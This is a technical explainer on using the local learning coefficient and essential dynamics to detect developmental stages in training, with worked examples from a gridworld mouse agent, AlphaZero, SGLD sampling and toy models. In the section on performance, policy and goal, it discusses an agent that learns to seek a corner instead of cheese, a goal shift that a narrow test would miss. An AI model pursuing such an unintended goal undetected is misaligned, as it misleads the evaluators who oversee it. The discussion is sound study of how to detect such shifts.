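# Detecting developmental stages in agent training with the local learning coefficient and essential dynamics

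## What a developmental stage of an agent is

A developmental stage is a period in a neural network's training that some measured signal distinguishes from the training before and after it. When the network is an agent, which chooses actions in an environment and learns from reward, a stage ought to correspond to a change in what the agent does. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent whose changes in behavior are easy to see. It moves a mouse around a grid of 11 by 11 open cells in search of cheese. Early in training, it goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are. Later, it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, where the cheese often is during training, and picks up cheese elsewhere only if it lies on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese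 wherever it is. The agent keeps heading for the corner for a long stretch of training, then switches to the cheese fairly quickly.

Elliott and colleagues dated these changes by writing a precise description of each kind of behaviour and having a program calculate how far the agent was from each description at successive points in training. This is feasible for an agent with four possible moves, but much harder for an agent whose behaviours nobody can list. The method also cannot detect a change that nobody thought to describe.

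Two measurements might work better because neither requires describing the behaviour in advance. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures roughly how much a network's parameters can change before its performance gets worse. Essential dynamics tracks a network's outputs over training and reduces them to a few dimensions.

Researchers had already reported stagewise learning in agents by other means. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about training step 32,000 and then improved fast. The network learned the value of the pieces first, picked up basic openings quickly between steps 25,000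 and 60,000, and then refined them for hundreds of thousands of steps. But here too the researchers had to supply the list of concepts, which they took from the chess engine Stockfish and from 116 concepts they had programmed themselves. When they decomposed the network's activity without the list, they could not explain most of the factors they found in its later layers.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

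Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. Each episode starts in some situation, and at each step the agent observes the current situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written w.

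The *return* of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the gridworld, the only reward is 1 for reaching the cheese. The return is therefore γᵀ⁻¹ if the agent reaches the cheese in T steps, and 0 if it runs out of time. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese in four steps gives a return of about 0.94, and reaching it in twenty gives about 0.68.

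Averaging the return over starting situations, and over the chance in the policy's own choices, gives the expected return R(w). *Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable value:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

An optimal policy has zero regret, and lowering regret is the same as raising expected return. Regret and expected return both depend on how often each starting situation occurs, so the same policy can have almost no regret when the cheese is nearly always in the corner and high regret when it could be anywhere.

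Training alternates between running a batch of episodes and taking gradient steps, which adjust the parameters w so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. AlphaZero's checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps over a run of a million. Any method that works from checkpoints can only narrow down the time of a change to the interval between two of them.

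Each checkpoint corresponds to a point in two spaces. *Parameter space* has one axis for every parameter, so each checkpoint is a point and training traces a path. A checkpoint's point in *output space* is the vector formed by running the network on a fixed list of inputs and joining the outputs together. For the gridworld agent, this list can include every possible input. The mouse can be in any of 121 cells and the cheese in any of the other 120, which makes 14,520 arrangements. With four action probabilities for each arrangement, the vector has 58,080 numbers and contains the entire policy. For chess or language, no list comes close to including every input, so the vector covers only a sample of what the network does.

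Many different parameter settings produce the same outputs, so a network's parameters can change while its outputs stay the same. Elliott and colleagues saw signs of this late in their runs, when their LLC estimates drifted down although the policy hardly changed. Because the LLC describes the neighbourhood of a point in parameter space and essential dynamics describes a path in output space, the two won't necessarily detect changes at the same times.

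### Performance, policy and goal

At least three things can change while an agent trains. Performance is the expected return over some chosen mix of situations. The policy is what the agent does in each situation. The goal is the outcome that the agent's behaviour aims at and brings about from many starting points and by different routes. "Goal" here describes behaviour and makes no claim about an inner life.

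A small example shows how they differ. The mouse is two cells below and two cells to the right of the top-left corner. In situation A the cheese is in that corner, and in situation B it is two cells to the right of the mouse. γ is 0.98, and the evaluator tests the agent only in situation A.

| Checkpoint | Moves in A | Moves in B | Return in A (measured) | Return in B (unmeasured) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
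| 1 | up, up, left, left | up, up, left, left | 0.94 | 0 | corner |
| 2 | left, left, up, up | left, left, up, up | 0.94 | 0 | corner |
| 3 | left, left, up, up | right, right | 0.94 | 0.98 | cheese |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the agent's policy changes only by swapping one shortest path for another, so its goal stays the same. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, its goal changes from the corner to the cheese, but its behavior in situation A stays the same. The measured return is 0.94 throughout.

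Adding situation B to the test helps little if B is rare. If B made up one test episode in a hundred, the expected return would rise by only 0.01 between checkpoints 2 and 3, and more than a third of hundred-episode tests would not include B.

Under this definition, a change of goal always changes the policy somewhere, but the policy can also change while the goal stays the same. A measurement that is sensitive to the policy may therefore respond to a harmless change of route just as it does to a new goal. It will miss the new goal entirely if its inputs include no situations like B.

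Changes of route also occur outside toy examples. In the chess opening called the Ruy Lopez, many players today consider two of Black's replies, knight to f6 and pawn to a6, equally good. McGrath and colleagues found that two of four AlphaZero training runs ended with about 90% of the probability on the knight move, and the other two with more than 85% on the pawn move. These differences are between runs, not between checkpoints of one run, but they show how far two policies can diverge without an obvious difference in quality.

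The gridworld agent goes through both sorts of change. Its first switch arguably leaves the goal alone, because an agent that only ever goes up or left ends up in the top-left corner anyway, after wasting some moves against the walls. The second switch, from the corner to the cheese, changes the goal. Elliott and colleagues remark that if training had stopped at step 2,000, one could call the policy "misaligned", assuming the designer wanted an agent that looks for cheese. A test with the cheese always in the corner would not have revealed the problem, because the corner-seeking agent and the cheese-seeking agent both take a shortest path there. Regret fell sharply at both switches because training also put the cheese in other places. Performance alone would therefore have been enough to find the boundaries, so this run is useful for checking a new measurement but is weak evidence that one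 is needed.

Identifying the agent's goal also takes some interpretation. Elliott and colleagues describe the corner-seeking policy both as heading for the corner, by way of the cheese when possible, and as moving up or left, towards the cheese when possible. The cheese is on a shortest path to the corner in 4,235 of the 14,520 arrangements (29%), and in those the agent collects it. A reader could interpret the agent as seeking the corner, or as seeking the cheese but not yet having learned to go right or down.

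### Where the two measurements come from

The LLC belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over parameters, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. In the textbook case, the posterior tightens into a bell curve around the best parameters. That result requires, among other things, that every small change in the parameters alters the model's predictions, and neural networks routinely violate this requirement. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out what happens instead. One consequence is that, once there is enough data, the posterior can jump from a region of simple solutions that fit moderately well to a region of more complex solutions that fit better. This is the theoretical reason for expecting learning to come in stages. However, it applies to an idealized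 Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relation to training by gradient steps as an open problem.

Essential dynamics comes from the study of proteins. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) analysed computer simulations of lysozyme, an enzyme from hen egg white, to see whether the motion of its atoms was concentrated in a few collective movements. They calculated how the atoms' coordinates varied together over time and extracted the directions of greatest joint variation. In a simulation in water, using one carbon atom from each link of the protein chain, 20 of 387 directions accounted for 90% of the motion. With all the atoms included, 35 of 3,792 directions did. They called this small set of directions "essential" and treated motion in the rest as small fluctuations.

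Hayward (2023), in *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods*, points out that essential dynamics is another name for principal component analysis and that other groups published similar findings at about the same time. He credits the name and the emphasis of the 1993 paper with getting the idea across. To apply the method to a neural network, one replaces the positions of atoms with the network's outputs, and moments of simulated time with checkpoints. The analogy is imperfect because Amadei and colleagues assumed a protein in equilibrium, which fluctuates around a typical shape, whereas a network in training mostly moves away from where it began.

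Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied both methods to two transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned from text, and the other had about 50,000 and learned to solve regression problems. They divided each network's training into five stages, then used separate tests to find out what the network had learned in each stage.

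In their work on transformers, Hoogland and colleagues use *stage* to mean a period of change, with boundaries where the LLC briefly levels off. In their gridworld work, Elliott and colleagues use *phase* to mean a plateau, a long stretch with a stable policy, and *phase transition* to mean the rapid change from one phase to the next. A stage in the transformer work is therefore closer to a phase transition in the gridworld work than to a phase.

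### What an agent adds to the problem

Whether the boundaries match changes in policy or goals is still an open question. A signal computed from parameters can change when the network's internal structure changes but its behaviour does not, and it may stay the same when a change of goal affects only rare situations. Hoogland and colleagues justified their boundaries empirically, by finding changes in behaviour or internal structure in most of the stages, and said that the theoretical reason the method works remained unclear. The corresponding check for an agent is to compare the boundaries with changes in its behaviour across many situations, including ones that are rare in training.

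It is also unclear whether methods developed on transformers work on reinforcement-learning agents. Hoogland and colleagues' transformers learned to predict known answers, and the source of their examples stayed the same throughout training. An agent gets rewards instead of answers, and its data come from its own behaviour, so a change of policy also changes what it learns from next. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the preprint of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain that they took the positions for their probes from a fixed set of human games because positions from self-play would have shifted along with the policy. Elliott and colleagues reworked the theory behind the LLC to handle rewards and shifting data. Their main theorem rests on an assumption that holds, for instance, when actions have no random effects and the network can represent an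 optimal policy. The condition on actions is met when moving a mouse around a grid, but not in a great many other tasks.

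## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Training lowers a *loss*, L(w), which measures how badly a network with parameters w performs on average. A language model's loss is high when it gives low probability to the words that come next. For agents, Elliott and colleagues adapted the theory so that regret replaces the loss. The LLC describes the loss near a local minimum w*, a setting of the parameters where no nearby setting has a lower loss. Roughly, it measures how quickly the volume of nearby settings with loss within a given tolerance of L(w*) shrinks as that tolerance is reduced.

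### Measuring the volume of good parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, a preprint later published at AISTATS 2025. They adapted Watanabe's global learning coefficient, which covers the whole parameter space.

The definition starts with a small ball around w* and a tolerance ε. V(ε) is the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too:

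V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, C is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the parameters to within half the error.

With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. Near the w⁴ minimum, the parameter can change more without raising the loss much, so this minimum is more degenerate and has the lower LLC.

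A regular minimum curves upwards like a bowl in all d dimensions. The good settings fill an ellipsoid whose d axes each shrink in proportion to √ε. The volume therefore shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. This is the largest value the LLC can take, and it is the same at every regular minimum of a given network.

The last example is a tiny network with two weights in series, which turns an input x into w₂w₁x. If it has to learn to output zero, its loss is w₁²w₂² (for inputs with a mean square of 1). The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is

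4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε)

The second term dominates for small ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular minimum with two parameters would have λ = 1.

When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of the terms' coefficients. For example, a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that enlarging the ball can lower λ but never raise it, because the most degenerate point inside determines the result. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ behaves like w₁² near the point (0, 1), so λ is 1/2. A ball around that point with radius greater than 1 also contains points where w₂ = 0, and there the loss behaves like w₂⁴, which lowers λ to 1/4.

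Researchers often call a solution with a higher LLC more complex, but this means complex for that particular network. Lau and colleagues showed this with a contrived one-parameter model, partly in reply to a critique by Skalse. The model mixes a simple function, with weight w⁸, and a random lookup table, with weight 1 − w⁸. λ is 1/2 if the right answer is the simple function, but only 1/16 if it is the lookup table, because of how the model happens to use its parameter. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are better behaved, but this dependence still makes it risky to compare the LLCs of two different architectures, a problem that comparing checkpoints of a single network avoids.

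### Why curvature cannot replace it

A simpler approach would be to measure the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of these directions with nonzero curvature, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures.

The Hessian's rank and trace don't distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one. The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, and the second derivative is also zero in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. At the origin, the losses w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁² (with w₂ unused) both have a Hessian of rank 1 and trace 2, but their LLCs are 3/4 and 1/2. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, and where they cross, its Hessian is zero but its LLC is still 1/2.

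The trace also has the drawback of depending on how the network is written down. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's outputs, but it does change the curvatures. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates affects the LLC. The proof depends on letting ε go to zero, because the volume does change at any fixed ε.

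### From volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The practical method samples parameters near w* and checks how much worse they are on average. It draws them from a localized Gibbs posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(w) − ‖w − w*‖² / 2σ² )

The first term favours settings with low loss. Here n is the number of training examples and β is called the inverse temperature. The larger their product nβ, the more closely the samples keep to low loss. The second term pulls the samples towards the checkpoint, and 1/σ² is the localization strength. The LLC estimate is

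λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

where E is the average over this distribution. The formula follows from Watanabe's free energy formula, which relates λ to the amount of posterior probability near w*. He showed that with β = 1/log n, and with sampling confined to a suitable neighbourhood, the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n.

One can check the estimator by hand for simple losses. Without localization, the loss L = w² gives a density proportional to exp(−nβw²), which is a bell curve centered at zero with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of w² equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of exactly 1/2. For L = w⁴, integration by parts shows that the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is exactly 1/4. Both results hold for any nβ and don't change if the loss is multiplied by a positive constant, so 0.01w² also gives 1/2.

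### Sampling with SGLD

For a real network, the average has no formula, and the usual way to approximate it is SGLD. The sampler needs the checkpoint w*, the training data, values for nβ and 1/σ², a step size h, a batch size and a number of steps. It then works as follows:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of examples, then compute the loss on the batch and its gradient, ∇L(w). Record the loss.
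3. Update the parameters, where ξ is a fresh vector of standard normal random numbers:
   w ← w − (h/2) · [ nβ·∇L(w) + (w − w*)/σ² ] + √h · ξ
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to produce a sequence of settings called a chain.
5. Discard the early part of the chain, the burn-in, when the sampler is still spreading out from w*. Average the remaining losses.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Running several independent chains from the same checkpoint and averaging their estimates reduces the noise, and the spread between chains indicates roughly how much remains. The computation required is modest, since each step of a chain takes about as much as an ordinary training step.

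Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. The loss w² shows why. With exact gradients and no localization, a long chain gives an estimate of 1/(2 − hnβ) instead of 1/2. This is 0.53 when hnβ = 0.1, a small overestimate, but it grows without bound as hnβ approaches 2. Steeper directions reach that limit at smaller step sizes, so the steepest direction in the network limits the step size for all the others. The chain then explores shallow directions slowly. With a loss of 0.01w² and the step size that gave 0.53, the variance after 500 steps is only 63% of its final value, so a chain that stops there underestimates λ.

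Lau and colleagues therefore recommend running the chain until the recorded loss is truly flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on linear networks they threw away the first 90% of each chain. They also suggest monitoring an acceptance rate borrowed from an older sampling algorithm, which falls when steps are too large to be accurate, and keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their preprint advises increasing the step size when the rate is too low, which must be a slip, because larger steps make the errors worse.)

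### What localization does to the estimate

Localization keeps the sampler near the checkpoint, but it also changes the answer. For a loss of c·w², the density is still a bell curve, now with variance 1/(2nβc + 1/σ²). The estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβc / (2nβc + 1/σ²)

The true value is 1/2 for every positive c. With nβ = 1,000 and 1/σ² = 200, the estimate is 0.45 for c = 1 but only 0.045 for c = 0.01. When c = 0.01, the 1/σ² term keeps the sampler so close to the checkpoint that the loss barely rises along the shallow direction.

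| Loss in one direction | True LLC | Estimate, 1/σ² = 1 | Estimate, 1/σ² = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.1w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01w² | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.045 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All the estimates use nβ = 1,000. The one for w⁴ with strong localization comes from numerical integration.)

With strong localization, the estimates for 0.01w² and w⁴ are almost identical, although the true LLC of the first is twice that of the second. A main reason for preferring the LLC to the Hessian is that it distinguishes quartic directions from quadratic ones, but at these settings the estimate does not distinguish them.

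This matters when comparing checkpoints. Suppose that between two checkpoints one direction steepens from 0.01w² to w². The LLC stays at 1/2, but the estimate rises tenfold. A rising curve can therefore mean that the network has become less degenerate, or just that directions it was already using have become steeper. The estimates can even rank checkpoints in the wrong order. A checkpoint with ten directions like 0.01w² has an LLC of 5 and an estimate of 0.45, while one with two directions like w² has an LLC of 1 and an estimate of 0.91.

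A sudden steepening isn't the change that the theory describes, but it is still a change, so the distortion might not matter to someone who only wants to know when a network changed. One check is to repeat the estimates with several localization strengths and see whether the rise remains.

The obvious remedy is weaker localization. Lau and colleagues suggest a strength between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, and warn that localization that is too strong can overwhelm the signal from the loss. If it is too weak, the sampler can drift into a region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. More data also helps, because the distortion disappears as nβ grows, but for c = 0.01 and a strength of 200, nβ would have to reach 90,000 before the estimate reached 0.45. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localized estimate approaches the true LLC under certain conditions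 on the strength, but they have not proved this or worked out the conditions.

The sampler settings must stay the same for every checkpoint, or the estimates will not be comparable. When Lau and colleagues tracked ResNet18, an image classifier, through training, they tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and kept those settings throughout. They had no true values to check the estimates against, so they relied on relative differences. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

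### Tests against known values

Exact values of the local learning coefficient are rare. Furman and Lau (2024) reported in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that nobody had yet calculated one for a deep nonlinear network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, but not for polynomials in more.

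The most realistic networks with known values are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of matrices. The two-weight network above is the smallest example. A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Aoyagi published a formula for the global learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

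Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each. Their SGLD estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range. The estimates were about as accurate at minima found by training as at constructed ones. Larger networks required smaller step sizes and longer chains, and every class from 100,000 parameters upwards used 50,000 steps.

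This test has a gap because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's best minima, while Lau and colleagues ran their sampler at randomly chosen ones. The formula's value was therefore only a lower bound on the correct LLC at those minima. They acknowledged this and said they did not expect the values to differ much.

Furman and Lau tested SGLD on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. They compared it with a slower algorithm that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using batches evidently reduced accuracy very little here. But both algorithms were estimating the same localized average, so their agreement doesn't show how close that average is to λ.

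Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed the gap in the test on linear networks by using newer mathematical results to construct minima whose own LLC is known exactly. Some of these minima are highly degenerate and others are more ordinary. They then compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two "preconditioned" versions, which adjust the step size for each parameter and take smaller steps where recent gradients have been large.

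All five samplers could be accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. The two preconditioned versions worked over a much wider range of step sizes. In the larger networks, they were also better at ranking pairs of minima, which matters more than absolute accuracy when tracking a training run. Hitchcock and Hoogland favour one of these two, RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, it produces absurdly high values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD can produce a plausible but wrong one. They saw the same difference in a small language model. Elliott and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler of this kind on their gridworld agent.

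Hitchcock and Hoogland also found that a sampler's error depends on the minimum. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at ordinary minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The preconditioned versions systematically overestimated it at ordinary minima, which the researchers could not explain. If nonlinear networks behave the same way, both errors would exaggerate the difference between a simple checkpoint and a complex one. The estimates would still rank the checkpoints correctly, but the height of a step in the curve would be unreliable.

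The tests behind these successes were limited in two ways. First, deep linear networks are a special case, because the LLC at each minimum is half the codimension of the set of minima around it (the number of parameters minus the set's dimension). For w⁴ in one dimension, that rule would give 1/2, but the true value is 1/4, so the tests include nothing like an isolated quartic minimum. Second, localization was very weak in both studies. For the larger networks, nβ was about 72,000 and the localization strength was 1, so localization would remove at least half of a direction's contribution to the estimate only if the loss along it were shallower than about 0.000007w². The tests therefore provide little evidence about estimates made with stronger localization or a much smaller nβ.

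The usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that this assumption fails for any deep linear network with more than one layer. They call the sampler's local correctness an "open theoretical problem".

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one, because there are still better parameters nearby.

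The estimator still returns a value when the checkpoint is not at a minimum, but that value can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss is w² and the checkpoint is at w = 0.05, where the loss is only 0.0025 above the minimum. With nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200, the sampler moves downhill and settles close to w = 0. The average loss of the samples is about 0.0005, which is lower than the loss at the checkpoint, so the estimate is −2.0. At the minimum itself, it would be 0.45. Raising the strength to 20,000 brings the checkpoint's estimate up to −0.39, but it also lowers the estimate at the minimum to 0.045.

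In a large network, positive contributions from other directions may hide the problem. The estimate is then positive but too low, by nβ times whatever reduction in loss the sampler finds. The error should be largest when the loss is falling fast and smallest on a plateau, so estimates made during a rapid change are the least reliable.

One defence of using the estimate on plateaus comes from Elliott and colleagues, who point out that it can be interpreted near any local minimum, not just the best one. They treat the agent's intermediate phases as regions around such minima. This is a reasonable approximation, but it can't be strictly true of the corner-seeking policy. That policy never moves right when the cheese is in the next cell to the right. Giving that move even a small probability would raise the expected return, so a better policy is always close by. The defence therefore works only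 if the slope in parameter space is too gentle for the sampler to follow. The recorded losses help check this, because a chain whose loss drops below its starting value has moved away from the checkpoint.

The other defence is empirical, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several studies in which the estimate and the network's behaviour changed at the same time during training. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate results at trained minima, but these are weaker support for using the estimate in mid-training, since those networks had trained for 50,000 steps and were presumably near the end of their descent. If the defence rests on the estimate changing when behaviour does, then the LLC estimate is a useful signal in mid-training but not necessarily a measurement of λ.

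*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows that the sampler can need careful tuning even in a very small network whose critical points, where the gradient is zero, are known. At the points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size could make the sampler jump to a different, lower-loss state. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains. The researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of points with similar loss, so that most chains stayed near the point where they started. Doing the same along a whole training run would mean giving up the fixed settings that make its checkpoints comparable.

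## From a coefficient curve to stage boundaries

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint gives a curve over training. Dividing the run into stages also requires a rule for which features of the curve count as boundaries. The usual rule is based on an analogy with the jumps that Watanabe's theory predicts for a Bayesian learner.

### Why a Bayesian learner jumps

A Bayesian learner that has seen n examples weights each parameter setting w by its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)). The loss L(w) must be the average negative log probability that the model assigns to those examples. The *free energy* F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight, so the posterior concentrates where F is lowest.

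The LLC enters through volume. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the region's lowest loss, L, carry little weight. What matters is roughly the volume of the settings within 1/n of the best, which is C · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1) by the volume formula with ε = 1/n. Multiplying this by exp(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

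A proper proof takes much more work. The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of n. With enough data, a better fit therefore outweighs lower complexity.

Suppose a complex region has a loss lower by δL than a simple region, and an LLC higher by δλ. Leaving out the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when n·δL = δλ · log n. The critical sample size n* therefore satisfies

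n*/log n* = δλ/δL

The function n/log n falls until n = e, where its value is also e (about 2.72), and rises from there. If δλ/δL is greater than e, the equation has two solutions. The smaller one lies between one and three examples, where a formula for large n does not apply, so n* is the larger one.

With δλ = 100 and δL = 0.1, the ratio is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. With δL = 0.001, the ratio is 100,000 and n* is about 1.4 million. The switch is abrupt in both cases. In the first, ignoring chance differences between datasets, the odds go from about 86 to 1 in favour of the simple region to 86 to 1 against it as the dataset grows by 100 examples.

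The omitted terms can move this point. If they add δc to the complex region's free energy relative to the simple one's, the condition becomes n·δL = δλ · log n + δc. In the first example, a δc of 100 raises n* to about 10,200, and a δc of 1,000 raises it to about 19,900. The prior contributes to δc because a region with low prior probability has a higher free energy. The omitted terms can also create a transition where the main terms alone predict none. If the second region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the main terms favour it at every sample size, and only a prior or another small term that counts against it could delay the switch.

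### From Bayesian jumps to gradient descent

In the Bayesian result, n is the size of the dataset. The posterior covers the whole parameter space at every n, so its mass can shift to a distant region without passing through the regions in between. Gradient descent moves one network along one path, and the number of training steps is not n. Each step follows the local slope of the loss and involves no tradeoff between loss and the LLC, so a barrier of high loss may keep the network out of a region that holds nearly all of the posterior mass.

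*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al.) proposes a looser connection. It calls a rapid move between plateaus during training a *dynamical transition*. Its Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that for every dynamical transition, a Bayesian posterior would make the same move at some sample size, though the reverse need not hold. Since training lowers the loss, the hypothesis implies that a dynamical transition should normally raise the LLC, which researchers can check.

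Chen, Lau and colleagues studied a network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover all six. Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters. Twelve are the coordinates of six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and the other six are biases added to the outputs. Because the arrows share two dimensions, they tend to form regular polygons. The researchers proved that many of these polygons are critical points of the loss and worked out the exact LLC for three of them.

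| Solution | What it does with the sixth input | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always outputs 0 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | always outputs 1/12, its average value | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | recovers it, roughly | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

A regular minimum with 18 parameters would have an LLC of 9. The hexagon's LLC is 8.5 because all six arrows can rotate together without changing the outputs. The first pentagon has three more free parameters, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, which lower its LLC by another 1.5.

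To test the Bayesian prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each of a range of sizes and sorted the samples by the shape of the arrows. The free energy formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at n = 601. In the samples, the switch happened between n = 600 and n = 700.

This is good agreement for a formula that holds only as n goes to infinity, but it depends heavily on the prior. The predicted size would be about 445 without the prior's contribution, and about 485 if the prior's standard deviation were doubled. The theory does not determine the constant term, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the prior accounts for most of it. The predicted switch is also fairly gradual in a network this small. The odds go from ten to one against the hexagon at about 470 examples to ten to one in its favour at about 730.

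The gradient descent experiments used 1,000 training examples and started the network near a four-armed cross. About a quarter of the 30 runs made a transition. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The networks spent long periods on plateaus whose loss matched that of known critical points. At each transition between plateaus, the loss fell and the LLC estimate rose, as the hypothesis predicts.

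However, the researchers did not observe any single transition in both settings. The one transition that was clear in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, never occurred under gradient descent. Gradient descent did move from a cross to a pentagon, but the formula puts the Bayesian version of that transition at about 380 examples, and below 400 the researchers could not classify the posterior samples with confidence. For the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, they inferred the Bayesian counterparts by calculating free energies, often with estimated LLCs. Six calculations supported the hypothesis and two were inconclusive.

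The timing can also differ. By the formula, the plain pentagon has a lower free energy than the one with the positive bias until about 1,600 examples, but gradient descent moved from the first to the second with a training set of 1,000. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the Bayesian transition happen at some n, but the mismatch means that n* does not predict when a network will change during training.

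### Criticism of the theory

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) is mainly about why neural networks generalize to new data. A large network could fit its training data with many functions, most of which would do badly on other data. Singular learning theory implies that the posterior concentrates on solutions with a low LLC. Skalse argues that the theory doesn't show these solutions to be simple functions that generalize well, because whether a low LLC goes with a simple function depends on how the model maps parameters to functions.

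His example is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x⁴. Each coefficient is the product of its own parameters, from one for the constant to five for x⁴. He claimed that x⁴ has a lower LLC than simpler functions that fit the data equally well. This seems wrong. If the inputs are varied enough to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether it is zero or not, so every polynomial in the model has an LLC of 5/2. But the general point doesn't depend on this example, and Lau and colleagues' lookup-table model does illustrate it.

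Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the toy-model study, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepted that a model of the kind Skalse had in mind could exist. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does take into account the model's map from parameters to functions, because the LLC depends on it. He added that the theory does bear on generalization, since a Bayesian learner's expected error approaches λ/n for large n.

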